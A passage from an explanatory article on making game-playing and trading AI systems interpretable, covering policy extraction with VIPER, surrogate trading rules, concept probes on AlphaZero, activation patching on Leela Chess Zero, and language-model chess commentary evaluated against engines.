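The second check was a tournament. Each method picked the half of the colours it rated most important, the program chose its move from those alone, and every pair of methods played 1,000 games. The winners were DeepShap (a fast approximation to Shapley values for neural networks), guided backpropagation, and a method that searches directly for a small set of pieces that preserves the program's choice. This last method often found pieces that led the program to the right move for a reason other than the actual line of four, which a tournament can't detect.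 The first check is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers had to assume that the three pieces in the line, which are why the move wins, were also why the network chose it.

Newer tests measure more directly whether an explanation predicts behaviour. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) trained three programs to play Crafter, a survival game. One sought diamonds, one hoarded items and one received a penalty for attacking monsters. A language model reads an explanation of a program and tries to predict what the program will do in a new situation. In line with Atrey's advice, the benchmark uses SHAP scores as useful but possibly noisy evidence and, for verification, relies on tools that change the situation and run the program again.

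The maps may still be useful in large numbers, because a pattern across thousands of them is easier to check than an interpretation of a single map. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracks how the maps change during training and argues that measuring them this way makes them a systematic tool.

### A tree that learns from its own mistakes

Unlike input scores, which explain one decision at a time, a surrogate model is meant to describe the whole policy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists 34 works that build such models for programs trained by reward, and half of those works use decision trees.

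The simplest way to get such a tree is to record a network's games and train the tree to predict its moves. This tends to fail because the recordings contain only situations that the network gets into. Once the tree makes a mistake, it is in a position the network never reached, which it wasn't trained to handle. Small errors also add up over a game. If a tree agrees with the network on 99 per cent of moves, and its errors are independent, it has only about a 60 per cent chance of matching the network for 50 moves in a row.

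*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) addresses both problems with a method called VIPER. The network plays first, and the method trains a tree on the recorded situations and choices. Then the tree plays, and the method records what the network would have done in every situation the tree reaches, including bad ones. It adds these answers to the data and trains a new tree. After many rounds, it keeps the tree that plays best.

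VIPER also makes the tree concentrate on situations where a mistake is expensive. It draws each situation s for training in proportion to

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the reward the network expects if it plays on as usual, and min Q(s, a) is what it expects after the worst available action. Suppose a program is playing Pong, a simple tennis game, and the ball is far away. It expects 0.90 if it moves correctly and 0.88 if it does the worst thing possible, because it has time to recover, so the situation has a weight of 0.02. With the ball about to pass the paddle, the figures might be 0.90 and 0.10. That situation has a weight of 0.80, and the tree trains on it 40 times as often.

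Bastani and colleagues extracted decision trees that played as well as the networks they came from and were simple enough for a computer to analyse completely. This let them prove mathematically, for example, that the tree for a toy version of Pong would never lose.

That proof applies only to the tree, not to the network. If an operator lets the tree make the decisions, the proof covers the system in use, and the tree's branches accurately show how it chose each move. Whether a person can follow those branches depends on the tree's size, as Quinlan's 177-node tree showed. If the network still makes the decisions and the tree is used only to explain them, the explanation is only as accurate as the tree's imitation of the network.

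### A trading program reduced to one rule

In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) tried this on a trading program. The original program used a large collection of decision trees to estimate the value of buying one unit of an asset, selling one short or doing nothing. Its inputs were the time, prices and volumes from an exchange's order book, which lists the offers to buy and sell that are waiting for a match. The surrogate was a linear policy, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the inputs.

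Unlike VIPER, their method can learn from a fixed set of recordings without querying the original again. It balances two aims. The first is to give each action about the same probability as the original does. The second is to focus training on the few moments when prices move a lot, because copying the original exactly gains very little in a quiet market. For this it uses the advantage, which is the original's estimate of how much better an action is than its average play.

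Almost all the weight in the resulting policy went to two inputs. The policy buys when the quantity wanted by buyers at the best price is greater than the quantity offered for sale, and sells when it is smaller. This order-book imbalance rule makes sense because more waiting buyers suggest that the price is about to rise.

Dispoto and colleagues describe the rule as profitable in the absence of transaction costs, and they tested it only without those costs, using a reward that counted only price changes. This is a serious limit because the rule may reverse its position whenever the longer queue changes sides, and every reversal would cost the trader the gap between the buying and selling prices.

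The rule also may not explain the original program. When the researchers measured how much that program used each input, most inputs ranked as important, but the rule uses only two and leaves out nearly all the others. They compare the two policies by profit, which the surrogate largely kept, but don't report how often the policies made the same trade. Similar profits don't show that both policies trade for the same reasons. Order-book imbalance is a well-known pattern, and a linear policy rewarded for taking good actions might find it regardless of what the original program was doing.

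An agreement rate would have helped, but a surrogate can have a high rate and still fail to explain the decisions that matter most. If the original system does nothing 90 per cent of the time, a surrogate that never trades agrees with it in 90 per cent of cases and explains none of its trades. Even when the two agree 97 per cent of the time, the 3 per cent of cases where they disagree could be the days of a crash.

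A surrogate can match all of a system's past decisions and still rely on a different input. Suppose the original system bought because a rival's price had risen, while the surrogate used the industry fund's price. The two would make nearly the same trades as long as those prices moved together. But if the rival alone announced bad news, the surrogate would predict a purchase that the original didn't make. To find this out beforehand, an engineer has to change one input while holding the other fixed, as Atrey did with the bricks.

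### Twelve thousand features or an old strategy

Sometimes a researcher can find the simple description by algebra instead of imitation. This happened in a dispute over very large forecasting models.

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024), forecast the monthly return of the US stock market from 15 standard economic and market indicators. They made up to 12,000 features from these by taking sines and cosines of random combinations of the indicators. They fitted a regression on only the latest 12 months, using a penalty that keeps the weights small. The strategy made money on months the model had not trained on, and did better as the number of features grew, although a traditional statistician would expect a model with 12,000 weights and 12 observations to forecast very badly. They also argued from theory that larger models should forecast better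 if the penalty is right, because they can come closer to the unknown true pattern.

Stefan Nagel's *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (2025) works out what such a model computes. With far more features than months, its forecast is a weighted average of the 12 past returns:

forecast = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₂r₁₂

A month gets a large weight w if its indicators resembled today's. Any regression with this kind of penalty can be written as a weighted sum of past returns, so the formula alone is not evidence of a particular strategy. Nagel's argument depends on which months get the large weights. Most economic indicators drift slowly, so within a single year the most recent months resemble today most. The model therefore buys when the market has recently gone up, which is momentum, one of the oldest strategies in finance. When the indicators change sharply, no past month looks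 much like today, so all the weights shrink and the model takes smaller positions.

If this is right, the model didn't learn momentum from the data. It would follow recent returns in any market with slow-moving indicators, and momentum happened to be profitable in the US. Nagel checked this with artificial data in which returns tended to reverse. A model that learned from the data should have bet against recent returns, but this one still followed them.

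Kelly and Malamud defended their result in *Understanding the Virtue of Complexity* (2025). Their theory doesn't depend on the 12-month example, and in separate work with Didisheim and Ke they found that models with very many factors described asset returns better than the usual small ones. Both sides could be right, since large models may well forecast better in general even if the profits in the original demonstration came from momentum. Nagel's explanation is short and faithful to the model. Because it follows from how the model works, it also covers new data, which is an advantage over a surrogate fitted to past trades.

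### Whether people can use the rules

A short rule may still not help the person who reads it. Michie's strictest test was whether a machine's rule improves human performance, and two groups of experiments have applied that test.

In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton and colleagues used Metagol, a program that learns logical rules from examples, to learn a concept that depends on how several objects relate to each other. People who saw only examples failed to work out the concept, but those who received Metagol's rule could apply it correctly to new cases. A machine can therefore teach people ideas that they find easy to use but hard to discover. The experiments also showed that the rules could become harder to understand when Metagol invented an intermediate concept and gave it a meaningless label.

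After that classification task, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues moved on to games in *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning* (2021). Participants played noughts and crosses disguised as a contest for islands and resources, so that they couldn't rely on what they already knew. Some received explanations based on rules for winning that a program had learned, while others learned by themselves.

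People given some of the explanations played significantly better than those who learned alone, but other explanations left people significantly worse off than having none. Ai and colleagues account for the difference with a "cognitive window", developed from Michie's human window, which sets two measurable limits. There is a limit to how much a person can take in to learn the rule, and applying the rule has to take less mental work than finding a move without it. A player who can find a win by trying each square in turn doesn't benefit from a correct rule that takes longer to carry out than the search.

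## Reading concepts inside chess networks

Input scores and surrogate models don't show what happens inside the network. Anyone who has a network's weights can record its activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. In the toy backgammon network, the activations after the blocking move were 0.750, 0.450 and 0.450. A strong chess network has thousands of unlabeled activations in every layer, but researchers can check whether they represent a human concept such as king safety.

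### A concept probe, step by step

A concept probe is a small model that predicts a human concept from a network's activations. Material balance, which beginners learn to count early on, makes a simple example:

1. Choose a concept that a program can label. Here the program counts 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, then subtracts the opponent's total. A player with a rook against a knight and a pawn is at 5 − 4 = +1.
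2. Run the network on many positions. For each one, record the activations in a single layer together with the label.
3. Fit a weighted sum of the activations to the labels.
4. Test the weighted sum on positions that played no part in the fitting.
5. Compare the result with baselines.

In the third step, the researcher chooses the weights w that minimise

average squared error + λ · Σ|wᵢ|

The second term penalizes large weights, and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes the probe sparse, so most of its weights end up at zero and it has to rely on a few activations. Researchers keep probes this simple because a large, flexible probe might learn to work out material balance by itself, and its success would then be no evidence about the network.

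A probe's usual test score, r², works like the R² for return forecasts, but it compares the probe's errors with the errors from always guessing the average label.

Suppose four test positions have balances of +1, −3, 0 and +2, and the probe predicts +0.5, −2.5, +0.5 and +1.5. Each prediction is off by 0.5, so the squared errors add up to 1. Guessing the average balance of 0 every time would give squared errors that add up to 14. The score is 1 − 1/14, or about 0.93.

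A score of 0.93 is hard to interpret on its own because the network's input already records what stands on every square, which determines the material balance. A network can make information about the position easier to read, but it can't add any that the input lacked. Researchers therefore fit the same kind of probe to the raw input and check whether the probe on the layer scores higher. They may also fit a probe to random labels, which should fail, or to a network with random weights.

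Chess suits probing because engines can label millions of positions. A trading network would be harder to probe, since no program can reliably label a moment in the market as a panic, for example.

### What AlphaZero's network contains

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi entirely by playing against itself, so it could not have learned any human concept by copying people. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed the chess network for about 200 concepts, using positions from 100,000 human games. They took 93 concepts from the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 8 and programmed another 116 themselves, including forks, pins and many features of pawn structure.

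The network has 20 layers with 16,384 activations each, and training lasted a million steps. By fitting a separate probe for each concept at each layer and at many stages of training, McGrath and colleagues could chart where and when each concept became readable:

| Concept | Result | Where in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8's total score | r² above 0.75 from 64,000 steps onwards | After 10 layers |
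| The opponent threatens mate in one | Predicted accurately | Improves throughout the network |
| The opponent can take the player's queen | Predicted accurately | Builds up over the early layers |
| Stockfish 8's score for all threats | Predicted less well | Peaks early, then drops sharply |
| Number of pawns on the same colour squares as the bishop | Predicted poorly | Low even at its peak |

Early in training, the probe could hardly predict Stockfish's total score from the network. The probe's accuracy began to climb after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000. Many other concepts started to appear at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run produced much the same pattern.

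For material, a probe could read each side's piece count from the raw input, so finding the count deeper in the network is little evidence that training produced it. The difference between the two counts became readable only after training, and was easier to read in deeper layers, which suggests that the network had learned to compute it.

Most of the concepts that the probes failed to find involve pawns. The network may not represent them, but the sparsity penalty could also be responsible. A position usually has more pawns than any other kind of piece, so a pawn concept may be spread over more activations than a sparse probe can use. Similarly, the drop in later layers may mean that the network used the information about threats and then discarded it, or that it kept the information in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

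McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe's prediction of the Stockfish score was furthest off. In 12 of them the prediction was much too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can leave out an imminent capture because its search will deal with it, but AlphaZero's network apparently takes the capture into account. So the probe extracted information close to Stockfish's score, but different from it in a way that a chess player would recognise.

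McGrath and colleagues also used Stockfish's concepts to predict AlphaZero's own estimate of who would win. Material began to matter in this prediction at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, examined games between successive versions before he saw these results, and his judgement agrees well with the probes. He thought that the version from 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 because it understood material, and that the version from 64,000 steps understood king safety better.

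Knowing the concepts isn't enough to explain why the network picks a particular move. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting weights and compared the networks' replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Two of the networks gave about 90 per cent of their probability to a knight move, and the other two gave nearly as much to a pawn move. In opening theory, there is no major difference between the two replies. The random starting weights are probably a large part of the faithful explanation for why one of these networks plays the knight move instead of the pawn move, and no chess concept accounts for their effect.

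### Present but perhaps unused

A successful probe shows that a layer contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses it. For example, an activation could track king safety perfectly while every later layer multiplies it by zero. A probe that reads this activation would score an r² of 1, yet erasing the activation would not change the network's moves.

The probe may also be detecting something that accompanies the concept, such as an even spread of checkers instead of a strong wall. Testing the probe on new positions won't reveal this if the two also occur together there. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

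To find out which concepts the network uses, a researcher has to change one and see whether the move changes. This is difficult in chess because changing one concept often changes another. If a queen is shielding its king from an enemy rook, for instance, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. A researcher can change the network's activations instead of the board, but this may produce a combination of activations that never occurs in real play, and the later layers may then output nonsense.

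### Swapping activations between two boards

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, avoided much of this problem by using activations from a real run of the network on a slightly different board. They studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, to find out whether it had learned to look ahead by itself. The policy network takes in one position and gives a probability for every legal move. Leela normally combines it with search, but they used the network alone.

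Leela's network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. It has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and each layer has 24 attention heads that pass information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that controls how much information one square receives from the other, so each head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights.

In one of the puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, its activations for h4 should affect that choice, even though the rook doesn't move there until two moves later, counting each side's moves separately.

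Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and kept only those that seemed to need look-ahead. They discarded any puzzle in which a much smaller network gave more than 10 per cent to one of the solver's moves, and any that Leela itself did not solve. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5 per cent. They then used a technique called activation patching:

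1. Make a corrupted copy of the position by adding or removing a pawn, or by moving another piece. Choose a change that makes Leela drop the solution but hardly affects the smaller network.
2. Run Leela on the corrupted copy and save its activations.
3. Run Leela on the original position, but in one layer replace the activations for one square with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the odds of the correct first move fall.

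Changing the square of the third move in layer 10 lowered the logarithm of those odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The square where the board was altered and the square where the first move lands also matter, as expected. Among the other 61 squares, even the most influential one in each puzzle lowered the logarithm by only 0.55 on average, which would take a 50 per cent move to about 37 per cent.

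Jenner and colleagues also traced how this information reaches the first move. One head in layer 12 often carries it from the third move's square to the first move's square, from h4 to g6 in the example. They set the attention weight linking those two squares to zero, one of about 1.5 million such weights in the network. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, this was enough to cut a move's probability from 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less. Setting all the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

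Other heads correspond to the way a particular piece moves. A rook head, for example, links squares that a rook could travel between. When the third move was a rook move, Jenner and colleagues blocked the rook heads from passing on information from the rook's destination square. Across all piece types, this kind of block was enough to lower a move's probability from 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less in 60 per cent of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other piece types had little effect.

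Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move from the activations. The probe was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the same probe on a network with random weights. This showed only that the information was present, but the patching and the cuts showed that the network used it.

These results support "the rook will mate on h4" as a faithful reason for some of Leela's sacrifices, but they don't support this kind of reason for every move. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely. In 83 per cent of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also could not describe the full procedure that the network follows.

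Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to longer lines. The probe found some information about the seventh move, which is the solver's fourth, in Leela's activations, but it was much less accurate there than for earlier moves. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the line led to checkmate, and another head played a larger part when it didn't. In positions where the first three moves all went to different squares, no single head had a strong effect.

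Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two good first moves, where Leela gave each move a probability of about a half. When he disrupted the square where the second move's follow-up would land, the odds of the first move often rose. This is causal evidence that the network's choice between the two moves depended on what could happen after the rejected one, which supports a contrastive explanation. He could not determine whether the network plans or only recognises elaborate patterns. Either way, the explanation may be useful to a player who asks, "Why not the other move?"

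### A checkmate found and dropped

Even a causal test can mislead if it covers only one part of the network. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) followed Leela's choice of move from layer to layer. They used the logit lens, which feeds a middle layer's activations straight into the network's final output stage. This shows the move the network would play if the remaining layers contributed nothing.

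They then let these shortened networks play each other:

| Last layer used | Rating |
|---|---|
| None (raw input) | 351 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1,082 |
| 12 | 1,356 |
| 13 | 1,670 |
| 14 (the full network) | 2,268 |

Play improves with depth, but throughout the middle layers the ranking of moves has almost nothing in common with the final ranking. In one mate-in-two puzzle, the early layers favoured captures, layer 9 favoured checks, and layer 12 favoured a quiet rook move. Only the final output gave the winning knight sacrifice.

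In other puzzles, a middle layer had the solution, sometimes an immediate checkmate, and a later layer replaced it. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. About 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent the network played a quiet move instead.

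Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on these positions to see whether look-ahead had failed. The square of the third move still mattered, though somewhat less than in the solved puzzles. A probe could still predict the third move in up to 79 per cent of cases, against 90 per cent for solved puzzles. Leela also estimates separately who is winning, and in 97 per cent of cases this estimate was better after the correct move than after the move it chose. The network contained the information needed for the right decision but still chose the wrong move.

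Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers were too cautious. To measure this, they again used the terms of Stockfish 8's evaluation. For each layer they calculated

Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before)]

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m, and c is the Stockfish score for one concept. Suppose a layer gives 0.5 to a move that improves the player's king safety by 20 centipawns, 0.3 to one that worsens it by 10, and 0.2 to one that leaves it unchanged. Then Δc is 10 − 3 + 0, or +7 centipawns. Early and middle layers put more weight on moves that threatened the opponent. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

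To test whether this caution caused the errors, they then pushed the layer 13 activations in the direction that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. Its success rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent. The same push recovered 71.7 per cent of the separate set of forgotten puzzles. Pushes in random directions had much less effect.

This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures, but it does not show that caution suppressed a finished solution in each case. With the push, the network also solved 34 per cent of the puzzles for which the logit lens had shown no correct solution at any layer. The push seems to have made the network's play bolder in general, which helps with puzzles because so many of them depend on a sacrifice. It also made the network fail 129 puzzles that it had previously solved. In ordinary games, the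 late layers clearly improve play. The last one alone adds about 600 rating points, a gap at which the stronger player can expect to score 97 per cent.

Sandmann and colleagues also tested whether training had taught Leela the wrong moves for such positions. The network learns to imitate the results of a search. When they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93 per cent of its visits on average, so training would have rewarded the right answer. The puzzles were probably unlike the positions the network had trained on. The complete program, which uses search, also finds most of the solutions given enough time.

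An analyst who probed a middle layer in one of these positions would find the checkmate there and might report that Leela was preparing it. The network did compute the checkmate, but the report would be wrong about the move. An explanation based on activations therefore has to trace the information all the way to the output. Jenner and colleagues did this by measuring its effect on the final odds, but only in puzzles that Leela solved. The searchless chess transformer has a similar design, so it might also look ahead to a winning line and then choose a different move.

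### Teaching a concept that has no name

A probe can only detect concepts that somebody has already defined. McGrath and colleagues also used a method without labels, which broke down the activations in each layer into 36 recurring patterns. Some were readable, such as one in layer 3 that counted how many enemy pieces could move to each square. But most patterns in the later layers, where the network is closest to its decision, remained unexplained.

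If AlphaZero has concepts that people lack, there may be no word for them, and researchers can't check an explanation of them against what players already know. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested such concepts by teaching them. They extracted concepts from AlphaZero's network, kept those that were new and teachable, and represented each one by typical positions. Four top grandmasters tried to solve such positions before and after studying examples, and all four improved.

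This is close to the teaching that Michie demanded of machines, and the pupils were already among the world's best players. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain knowledge that people lack, and that people can learn it.

However, four people is a very small sample. If studying had no effect and each grandmaster was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would still improve one time in 16. There was also no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the format, or from learning that AlphaZero tends to favour surprising moves, rather than from learning any particular concept. A second group could have studied the same number of AlphaZero's positions, chosen without regard to the concepts. If the first group had then improved more, the difference could be attributed to the concepts.

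The test also used positions chosen to illustrate the concepts, so doing better on them doesn't show that a grandmaster will win more games. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) reviewed 84 groups of chess studies from 2023 to 2026. They caution that even when people perform better with a machine's help, this doesn't establish that the two complement each other.

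The teaching result also does not show that a concept caused AlphaZero to play any particular move. To test that, researchers would have to change the relevant activations in the position where the move was played and see whether AlphaZero chose a different one, as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela.

People can also learn from a program that offers them no concepts, as backgammon players did when they copied TD-Gammon's opening moves. The chess positions that Schut and colleagues used may convey more than isolated moves do, because a player can compare several examples of one concept and work out what they share. Higher scores alone would not show whether the four grandmasters did this or could have put the concept into words.

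## Turning engine judgements into words

The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's positions had to work out what the positions had in common. Most players would rather read a sentence or two of explanation, like an annotator's note beside a move. A neural network has no named terms like QBKG's that could be turned into such notes, so researchers now usually have a language model write them and try to keep them consistent with a chess engine's calculations.

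### Comments learned from annotated games

In 2018 Jhamtani and colleagues trained a network to produce short comments on chess moves, using comments that players had written on GameKnot, an online chess site. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (Kim, Goh and colleagues, 2024) compared this network with newer methods. For one queen move, the network produced "Black moves his queen to a safe square", which would fit thousands of other queen moves.

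GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, wrote three times as much per move and got more of it wrong. Commenting on the same queen move, it wrongly credited Black with avoiding exchanges. Kim and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4o an engine's evaluation and the results of concept probes on Leela's activations. The probes detect 21 terms from the old Stockfish evaluation, such as king safety and passed pawns. The system applies them before and after the move and gives GPT-4o the concepts whose scores changed most. For the queen move, these included Black's passed pawns, and GPT-4o's new comment was that the queen supported a pawn on its way to promotion.

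Five players, all with ratings above 1500 on the website Chess.com, judged comments on 50 moves. These are their average scores, from 0 to 1:

| Source of the comment | Correctness | Completeness | Words per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players on GameKnot | 0.62 | 0.30 | 15.6 |
| Network trained on their comments | 0.63 | 0.15 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.40 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o with an engine's evaluation | 0.43 | 0.49 | 26.2 |
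| GPT-4o with the evaluation and concepts | 0.60 | 0.59 | 28.5 |

With both kinds of help, GPT-4o was about as accurate as the GameKnot players and much more thorough. The rate of errors involving illegal moves or missing pieces fell from 46 to 20 per cent, but the rate of errors about long-term advantages stayed at 28 per cent.

The comments also don't explain Leela's decisions, because people on GameKnot chose the moves. At best, the probes show how Leela's internal representation of the position changed after a person's move.

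### Motifs that a computer can check

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) explains an engine's move by contrast, identifying what becomes true after that move but not after the alternative. Its method, BinProp, describes these differences using motifs, which are properties that a position either has or lacks. A language model writes each motif as a short program that returns True or False, so a computer can check it on any number of positions.

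BinProp first builds a collection of motifs that it can reuse for any move. It tests them on 200,000 positions from games between strong Lichess players. In half of these, the winning set, Stockfish puts the player to move 125 to 250 centipawns ahead. In the other half, the losing set, that player is behind by the same amount. The language model makes 100 attempts, and each goes through the same steps:

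1. The model writes a motif.
2. The system runs the motif on both sets and calculates its separation score, Δ, which is the share of winning positions where it is true minus the share of losing positions where it is true. The score must be above 1 percentage point.
3. The system checks for overlap. Of the winning positions where the new motif is true, it counts how many also satisfy an older one. If more than 70 per cent do, it rejects the new motif, unless the new one has a higher Δ than every motif it overlaps with, in which case it replaces them.
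4. The model receives the result and, after a failure, some positions that show what went wrong.

Take the motif that the player to move is ahead in material. It returns True for 61.5 per cent of the winning positions and 5.5 per cent of the losing ones, so

Δ = 61.5 − 5.5 = 56 percentage points

Few motifs come close to this. The median Δ in a language model's collection was between 2.5 and 9 points. A material lead does not explain 38.5 per cent of the winning positions, so the other motifs have to account for those.

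The overlap test stops the model from resubmitting an idea in another form. One later proposal covered positions where a player has an extra piece, or a rook for a knight or bishop, but may be short of pawns. It was true in 10,870 winning positions, and in all of them the player was also ahead in material. Its overlap was therefore 100 per cent and its Δ was only 9.7 points, so the system rejected it.

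To explain a particular move, BinProp uses examples from Stockfish, which plays on from the move and from the alternative. This gives one group of positions where the advantage remains and another where it doesn't. A motif's fit is either the share of the first group where it is true or the share of the second group where it is false, whichever is lower. BinProp ranks the motifs by Δ × fit and reports the top few.

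Suppose there are four positions in each group. A material lead is present in three of the first group and none of the second, so its fit is 0.75 and its rank value is 0.56 × 0.75 = 0.42. A second motif, that the player has more legal moves than the opponent, has a Δ of 14.7 points. It separates the two groups completely, so its fit is 1 and its rank value is 0.147 × 1, or about 0.15. BinProp would list the material lead first, although the second motif better describes the difference between these two moves.

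The final step turns motifs into prose. A script fills in sentence templates with the pieces and squares that form each motif, and a language model rewrites the result. A script then checks the claims it can verify against the board, such as where the pieces stand.

### The pawn on d6

A motif can separate the two groups and still be useless as a reason. In one of Press and Golubev's examples, Black's best move is a pawn capture on d4 and the second-best is a queen capture on b5. The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" is true in the positions that follow the first move and false in those that follow the second, but a player learns almost nothing from it about why Black stands better.

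Press and Golubev catch such motifs with "nearby negatives". They follow a line that starts with the best move, but near the end they have the player choose a weaker move that loses the advantage. The board looks much the same, and the pawn is still on d6, so the motif wrongly returns True.

They test each motif on 24 positions that the language model has not received: eight where the advantage survives, eight that follow the weaker first move, and eight nearby negatives. The motif's generalization score is the lowest of its accuracies on the three groups. If the pawn stays on d6 in all eight nearby negatives, the motif misclassifies them all and scores 0, even if it classifies the other 16 positions correctly.

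The test used 100 positions from master games, without forced mates or overwhelming advantages. For comparison, each language model also received four examples from each of the first two groups and wrote three motifs directly, without the collection:

| Language model | Prompted directly | With BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.102 | 0.174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.062 | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.173 | 0.214 |
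| Kimi-K3 | 0.079 | 0.216 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.051 | 0.233 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.085 | 0.254 |
| Opus 5 | 0.049 | 0.291 |
| Fable 5 | 0.031 | 0.296 |

All eight averages rose, though DeepSeek's gain is small enough that it could be due to chance. Anthropic's Fable 5 had the lowest score when prompted directly and the highest with BinProp. One motif it gave when prompted directly was that White's queen is on d1 and Black's is on a5. This motif fitted all the examples but failed on every nearby negative.

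It is less clear which part of BinProp produces the gain. In shorter runs with about the same amount of text, Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 did better when they proposed motifs without any feedback, while GLM-5.2 did worse, but Press and Golubev ran each condition only once. The ranking formula also seems to matter little. In a separate comparison of four models, choosing at random among the motifs that fitted the examples at least half the time worked about as well as using the formula. Checking the fit was essential. When motifs were selected by Δ alone, Qwen3.5 scored 0.178 with that check and 0.016 without it.

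The scores are also low in absolute terms. A program that answered True or False at random would get about half of each group right, and its score, the lowest of its three accuracies, would average about 0.35. That is higher than any language model's result in the table. The readable motifs probably do worse because a motif that is wrong about one nearby negative is often wrong about most of them, which pulls its score towards zero. The score can help to compare readable motifs with each other, but an average of 0.296 is weak evidence that they capture what makes a move good.

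Better evidence comes from using the motifs to judge positions. Press and Golubev drew many sets of ten motifs, gave each motif a weight and tested how often choosing a continuation by the weighted sum gave the same result as Stockfish. Sets with higher generalization scores matched Stockfish's choices more often, with a correlation of 0.66.

The better collections also tend to contain more complicated motifs. In the collections from Fable 5 and Opus 5, 76 per cent of motifs combine at least two chess concepts, compared with 32 per cent in the two lowest-scoring collections. One of Fable 5's motifs can be true because of a profitable capture, a weak pawn, an advanced passed pawn or an attack on the king. A player needs to know which of these applies, so the script that writes the explanation records which part of the program returned True. As with Quinlan's decision tree, a rule can become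 more accurate but harder for a person to use.

### What chess masters preferred

Fifteen titled players compared explanations from BinProp with explanations from direct prompting. For each pair of positions, they read two explanations by the same language model, with the methods unnamed, and chose the one that better explained why one position was better for White or Black. They preferred BinProp in 59.9 per cent of 232 choices. The 95 per cent confidence interval, 48.5 to 70.9 per cent, includes the 50 per cent that would mean no preference.

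Two players who judged the same question gave the same answer only 63 per cent of the time. On questions where everyone agreed, players chose BinProp 74.6 per cent of the time, but only 71 choices remained and the interval still included 50 per cent. The evidence for the generalization score was slightly stronger. On those unanimous questions, players chose the higher-scoring explanation 77.5 per cent of the time, with an interval from 52.9 to 95.2.

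These preferences measure the plausibility of the finished prose. The generalization score tests only the programs behind that prose, so a motif could score well and still end up in a sentence that players dislike.

### Go, draughts and shogi

Press and Golubev ran the same procedure on three other games, with a suitable engine for each:

| Game | Models that improved | Range when prompted directly | Range with BinProp |
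|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 8 of 8 | 0.051–0.245 | 0.149–0.314 |
| Draughts | 7 of 8 | 0.130–0.425 | 0.241–0.528 |
| Shogi | 8 of 8 | 0.086–0.300 | 0.233–0.336 |

In Go, a typical motif from direct prompting required three black stones on a fixed part of the board. BinProp found properties that apply anywhere on the board, such as having fewer stones in groups that the opponent could soon capture. In draughts, Fable 5's score fell from 0.355 to 0.241, so the method evidently doesn't suit every combination of model and game, even though Fable 5 had the best results in chess and Go. Some of the shogi gains are very small, the smallest being 0.016. Draughts is the only game in which any model's average exceeded 0.35, the score that random answers would get.

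Press and Golubev also applied BinProp to AlphaGo's move 37. They compared it with KataGo's three highest-ranked alternatives and found three motifs that held eight moves after AlphaGo's choice but not after the others. This may help a Go player understand the move. But the alternatives and estimates came from KataGo, a different program, so the motifs can't show why AlphaGo chose the move.

### A language model that reads Leela's activations

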